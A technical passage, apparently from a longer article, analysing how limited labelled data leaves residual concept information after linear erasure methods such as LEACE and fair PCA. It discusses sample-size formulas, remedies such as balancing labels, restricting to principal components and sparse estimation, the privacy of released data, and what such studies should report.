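If the 39 phone classes are equally common and speech has 50 frames per second, five hours of recordings supply about 23,000 frames per phone. Erasure removes 38 of the 768 dimensions, and each class average keeps an error of squared length 730/23,000 = 0.032 in the other 730. The score for the correct phone is then 0.18 standard deviations above the scores for the others, which raises accuracy from 2.6% to 3.7%. Adding the same gain to the real baseline of 7.8% gives about 9%. For accuracy to reach 29.6%, the fitting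 data would have to be equivalent to only about 12,000 independent frames, or one for every 1.5 seconds of speech.

Several things could produce such an excess:

- The examples may be far from independent. Neighbouring frames come from the same sound, all the frames in the fitting data come from 40 speakers, and a collection of biographies may contain near-copies.
- The fitting and test data may differ systematically. The HuBERT test used other speakers, and the way a voice shapes each phone varies from person to person.
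- The classes may have very different shapes, which can lift accuracy above the majority baseline if the probe's training doesn't end at the constant solution.
- Rounding or a numerical cut-off may leave a small part of the mean difference in directions with very little variance, where an unpenalised probe can amplify it.

The published accuracies don't distinguish between these causes. A learning curve like those from Jin and colleagues would narrow them down, especially if it varied the number of speakers or sources separately from the number of rows. Sampling error shrinks as independent sources are added, but a numerical remainder or a difference in class shape does not.

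## Ways to reduce the error

For a strong concept, the squared separation that survives erasure is about (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)). A remedy therefore has to raise the number of labels n, bring the share of positives p closer to one half, or lower the number of dimensions d in which the estimate can go wrong. Some common remedies do none of these. (Unless the text names a source, the figures below follow from the earlier formulas and are not measurements.)

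### More labels, and more of the rare class

Adding labels always reduces the error, but slowly. Balancing the classes reduces it further for the same number of labels. With 10,000 labels, half of them positive, in 768 dimensions, τ² is 0.31 and a strong concept still has an AUROC of 0.65 after erasure. With 10% positives, τ² is 0.85 and the AUROC is 0.74. The unbalanced sample would need 27,800 labels to match the balanced one.

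This comparison assumes that the labeller can choose what to label. A random sample of 10,000 from a population that is 10% positive contains only 1,000 positives, and discarding 8,000 negatives to balance it would raise τ² to 1.53. Screening the examples with a keyword search or a rough classifier before labelling finds more positives for the same money. But screening tends to find typical positives, whose average may differ from that of all positives, and more labels won't correct that bias.

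If a positive example costs more to obtain than a negative one, the best sample for a fixed budget has more negatives than positives, rather than equal numbers. Minimising 1/n₁ + 1/n₀ for a fixed total cost c₁n₁ + c₀n₀ gives n₁/n₀ = √(c₀/c₁). When positives cost nine times as much, the best sample has three negatives for each positive.

An eraser that works within subgroups needs enough examples in each of them. He et al. advise data owners to check this, and required at least 50 examples for fitting in every combination of task label and concept label. But as the Broden example showed, 50 examples of a class are far too few for accurate erasure in 768 dimensions.

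### Erasing again with fresh labels

Fitting a second mean projection on the same data has no effect. Fitting it on a fresh batch of labels removes more of the concept, but no more than one eraser fitted on the pooled batches would, as the calculation for iterative erasers showed. The average of the separate erasers' estimates is closer to the true mean difference than any other direction they remove, and pooling equal batches gives the same average.

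In the 1,024-dimensional simulation, eight erasers with 1,000 labels each together leave an AUROC of 0.69, the same as one eraser with 8,000 labels, but they remove seven more directions. With LEACE, removing a useless direction changes the representation by only about 1/d of its total variance on average. Mean projection in the original coordinates can do much more damage, because sampling noise is largest where the data vary most. In the earlier example with one very high-variance direction among 768, removing a direction that is pure noise deletes about two thirds of the total variance on average.

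Hospitals or companies can pool their data without sharing raw examples. Each sends its two class averages and the number of examples in each class, and the weighted averages give the same mean difference as the combined data. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis*, keep running averages of this kind for data that arrive in blocks and are then discarded.

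### Removing extra directions

Another idea is to remove some extra directions for safety. After erasure, the remaining mean difference of a strong concept is mostly sampling noise, which in whitened coordinates points equally in all d − 1 remaining directions. If someone removes m more directions without using new labels, they take away on average a share m/(d − 1) of the squared leftover:

D′² → D′²(1 − m/(d − 1))

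With 8,000 labels in 1,024 dimensions, removing 100 extra directions lowers the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.68. Lowering it to 0.55 this way would require removing about 955 of the remaining 1,023 directions.

Directions fitted to the concept remove more of it than arbitrary ones. Jin and colleagues removed ten classifier directions, one after another, from photographs of hands. They fitted the directions on about 800 examples, then trained and tested the probe on photographs from other videos. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.822 to 0.665. Ten arbitrary directions out of 1,024 would have removed about 1% of the squared separation.

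### Looking for the direction in fewer dimensions

An eraser can instead estimate the direction within the leading q principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. It then ignores the noise in the other d − q dimensions, but leaves any part of the concept there untouched. Let h be the share of the squared separation outside the leading components, and take the components of the within-class covariance so that whitening doesn't mix them. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add:

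D′² ≈ hD² + 1/(1/((1 − h)D²) + 1/τ_q²), with τ_q² = (q − 1)/(np(1 − p))

For a strong concept, the restriction reduces the error when hD² < (d − q)/(np(1 − p)), that is, when the ignored dimensions contain less signal than noise. More labels reduce the noise but not the signal, so a restriction that reduces the error in a small sample will increase it once the sample is large enough.

The table gives the AUROC after erasure for a concept with D = 2 in 768 dimensions, with balanced classes and q = 100.

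| Labels | Share of concept outside | One line, all dimensions | One line, leading 100 only | Two lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2% | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2,000 | 40% | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 20,000 | 2% | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 100,000 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The eraser in the last column avoids this choice. It splits the estimated mean difference into the part inside the leading components and the part outside, and removes both as separate directions. Their span contains the lines that the other two erasers remove, so this eraser never leaves more signal than either of them. It also makes the class averages exactly equal in the fitting data, unlike the restricted eraser. It removes one more dimension than the other two. It doesn't require knowing h, but nobody seems to have tested it on real representations.

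The share h must refer to whitened coordinates. In the earlier example with a mean difference of (2, 0.1) and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the narrow coordinate accounts for 0.25% of the squared length of the mean difference but 20% of the squared separation. An analyst who looked only at the raw mean difference would drop that coordinate.

Finding the principal components takes no labels. Mitliagkas, Caramanis and Jain (2013), in *Memory Limited, Streaming PCA*, prove that on the order of d log d samples are enough if the covariance is the identity plus a few stronger directions. Real data are less regular, and the restriction to these components works only if they are stable. McIntosh (2021), in *Comparison of Canonical Correlation and Partial Least Squares analyses*, sets the same condition for reducing data to principal components before canonical correlation analysis, which whitens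 the cross-covariance. This reduction helped when high correlations among the variables made the method's directions less reproducible.

Discarding the other principal components also removes the part of the concept that lies in them, but makes the representation much less useful for other tasks. Öztürk and colleagues cut 512-dimensional face representations down to between 22 and 128 principal components before applying LEACE. A neural network then predicted gender about as well as it did without LEACE. Truncation alone brought all the attackers' gender predictions close to chance only at settings where the system recognised at most 5.1% of genuine matches, at a false match rate of one in 1,000.

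### Sparse and shrunken mean differences

Restricting the estimate to q components gives each component a weight of either one or zero. Graded weights are possible as well. If a block of components holds a squared separation s and noise of squared length t, the best weight for its part of the estimated mean difference is s/(s + t). The single line built with these weights leaves

D′² ≈ Σ 1/(1/s + 1/t)

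with the sum over blocks. Removing each block's part as its own direction leaves the same amount and doesn't require the weights, which is how the two-line eraser works. If the concept is spread over the blocks in proportion to the noise, the sum reduces to the ordinary formula and weighting gains nothing.

Sparse estimation keeps only the coordinates of the mean difference that stand out from the noise. In the simulation by Jin and colleagues, the concept occupies a single coordinate, where the true mean difference is 1.6. With 100 labels, the noise in each of the other coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the largest of 1,023 such errors is typically a little below 0.2 × √(2 ln 1,024) ≈ 0.74. Setting everything below 0.74 to zero would usually leave only the correct coordinate, which would make the eraser exact. Plain mean projection left an AUROC of 0.881 with the same number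 of labels.

A random rotation of the coordinates destroys this advantage. The true difference in each coordinate is then about 1.6/√1,024 = 0.05, which is below the threshold even with 8,000 labels. Sparsity is therefore an assumption about how a network arranges its concepts, and one has to check it on held-out data for each concept. Like the restricted eraser, a sparse one does not make the class averages exactly equal in the fitting data unless it also removes the plain mean difference.

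### What unlabelled data can do

Unlabelled examples, like shrinkage, improve only the covariance estimate, so they limit the damage that LEACE does but do not reduce the leak. In the earlier example with 1,000 labels in 768 dimensions, estimating the covariance from 100,000 unlabelled examples would cut the spurious variance from 3.3 to 0.008. Even knowing the overall average exactly would not reduce the leak, because with equal class covariances the error in that average is uncorrelated with the error in the mean difference.

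The direction changes only if something labels the new examples. One could score them along the estimated direction, split them at the midpoint, and compute a new mean difference from the two groups. For balanced Gaussian classes in whitened coordinates, this difference is on average

(2Φ(t) − 1)δ + 4φ(t)u, with t = ½D cos θ

where u is the unit vector along the old estimate and φ the normal density. The second term brings back the old error, because the split itself depends on u. For a strong concept, that term is small. With D = 4 and 1,000 labels, the eraser leaves an AUROC of 0.87, and adding 100,000 examples labelled in this way would lower it to 0.56. With D = 1, the AUROC falls only from 0.73 to 0.72.

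These figures depend heavily on the Gaussian assumption. In real data, the misclassified examples are often unusual members of their class, and leaving them on the wrong side biases the direction no matter how many examples there are.

### Sample sizes for fair PCA

Fair principal component analysis (fair PCA) combines erasure with dimension reduction by finding the k dimensions that preserve the most variance while hiding a demographic attribute. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version in which no linear function of the output is correlated with the attribute in the fitting data. This makes the group averages equal, and for k = d − 1 the method projects onto the same subspace as SAL. The paper also proves that for Gaussian groups with equal covariances the condition hides the attribute from every classifier, but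 only in the limit of infinite data.

According to Lee and colleagues, earlier work on fair PCA gave no guarantees for finite samples. They call a problem learnable if, for any two tolerances and any failure probability, a finite number of samples is enough to meet both. One tolerance limits the loss of variance, and the other, ε, limits how much of a unit vector in the attribute's subspace survives in the output. If the attribute has one direction, ε corresponds to the sine of the tilt.

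Their theorem adds up several terms. The one for the mean difference, without constants and logarithms, is

n ≥ σ²/(p_min g²ε²)

where p_min is a lower bound on the share of the smaller group, g is the length of the mean difference (if the method removes nothing else), and σ² measures the squared length of the noise in one example. For Gaussian data with unit variances, σ² is of order d. The bound then depends on dimension, class balance, concept strength and tilt in the same way as the formula n ≈ (d − 1)/(p(1 − p)D² sin²θ).

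The full theorem is much too pessimistic for deciding how many labels to collect. It replaces ε with the smallest of three quantities, one of which is at most about α/√(dk), where α is the failure probability. With d = 768, k = 10 and α = 5%, the sine of the tilt would have to be below 0.0006. For balanced groups and D = 2, that takes over a billion samples, ignoring constant factors. The requirement is this strict in order to guarantee that the algorithm finds the right principal components after erasure, and hiding the attribute doesn't need it. If the method also removes directions in which the groups' second moments differ, the bound gains terms with the cube of an eigenvalue gap in the denominator.

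Reducing the dimension lowers the leak, since a probe restricted to k dimensions can use only the noise in those k. Lee and colleagues applied their method to full-resolution face photographs, with 38,804 pixels per colour channel, and kept 1,000 dimensions. For a balanced attribute and about 160,000 photographs, the strong-concept formula gives an AUROC of 0.76 in all dimensions and 0.54 in the 1,000 kept. But reducing the dimension can also remove much other information. On census data with 97 features, the ten dimensions that Kleindessner and colleagues kept held 19.6% of the variance, compared with 21.8% for ordinary PCA.

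### Fitting on the data to be released

When the data to protect are a fixed, labeled collection that the owner already has, the owner can fit the eraser on that collection, which makes the class averages in the release exactly equal. A vocabulary of word vectors is one such collection; *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) treats it as finite because the number of English words is finite. On the chest X-rays, fitting the eraser on the data to be released brought linear probes trained on other patients down to about chance once the eraser targeted the right directions.

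It doesn't protect against someone who already knows the labels of some released records. A probe trained on one part of the fitting data scores below chance on the rest, as the section on measurement showed, and an attacker who knows this can reverse its predictions. Suppose the attacker knows a share f of the labels and uses the mean difference as a probe. For a strong concept, the separation achieved is

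τ√(f/(1 − f)) if the owner fitted the eraser on the release, and
τ√(f/(1 + f)) if the owner fitted it on a separate sample of the same size.

With 1,000 balanced records in 768 dimensions and 10% of the labels known, these give AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.65, so fitting on the release is no safer here than fitting on separate data. With 100,000 records, the reversed probe reaches only 0.52, so the risk is mainly to small releases. He and colleagues assume an attacker who knows some of the released patients' labels, but they did not test the reversal, because the attacker in their released-data experiment trained on patients outside the fitting data.

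Records that arrive later are no better protected than any other new data. Refitting the eraser on the enlarged collection and publishing everything again would be worse, because the old and new erasers remove slightly different lines, with no direction in common. Anyone who has both versions of a record and enough information to work out both erasers can reconstruct the original representation, including the concept, so the owner should publish each record only once.

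### What to report

An AUROC after erasure means little without the sample sizes behind it. A report that lets readers judge the error should state:

- the number of fitting examples in each class, and how many independent people, recordings or documents they come from. If the eraser should also work within subgroups, the report needs these counts for each subgroup;
- the dimension d, the number of directions removed, and any truncation, scaling or shrinkage;
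- the cosine between the mean differences from two independent halves of the fitting data, in whitened coordinates;
- the AUROC before and after erasure on sources that neither the eraser nor the probe has seen, without flipping scores below 0.5;
- the number of examples in each class that trained the probe, its penalty, and the result of a nonlinear probe;
- how often the researchers had already used the test set.

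A significance test can't replace the split-half cosine. In a survey of 11,669 people, McIntosh found a pattern linking two sets of answers that was statistically significant (p = 0.004) but did not reproduce reliably between training and test samples. Repeated use of a test set is also easy to overlook. Jin and colleagues disclose that they evaluated 1,865 configurations on their official test data, and they kept those results out of their main tables.
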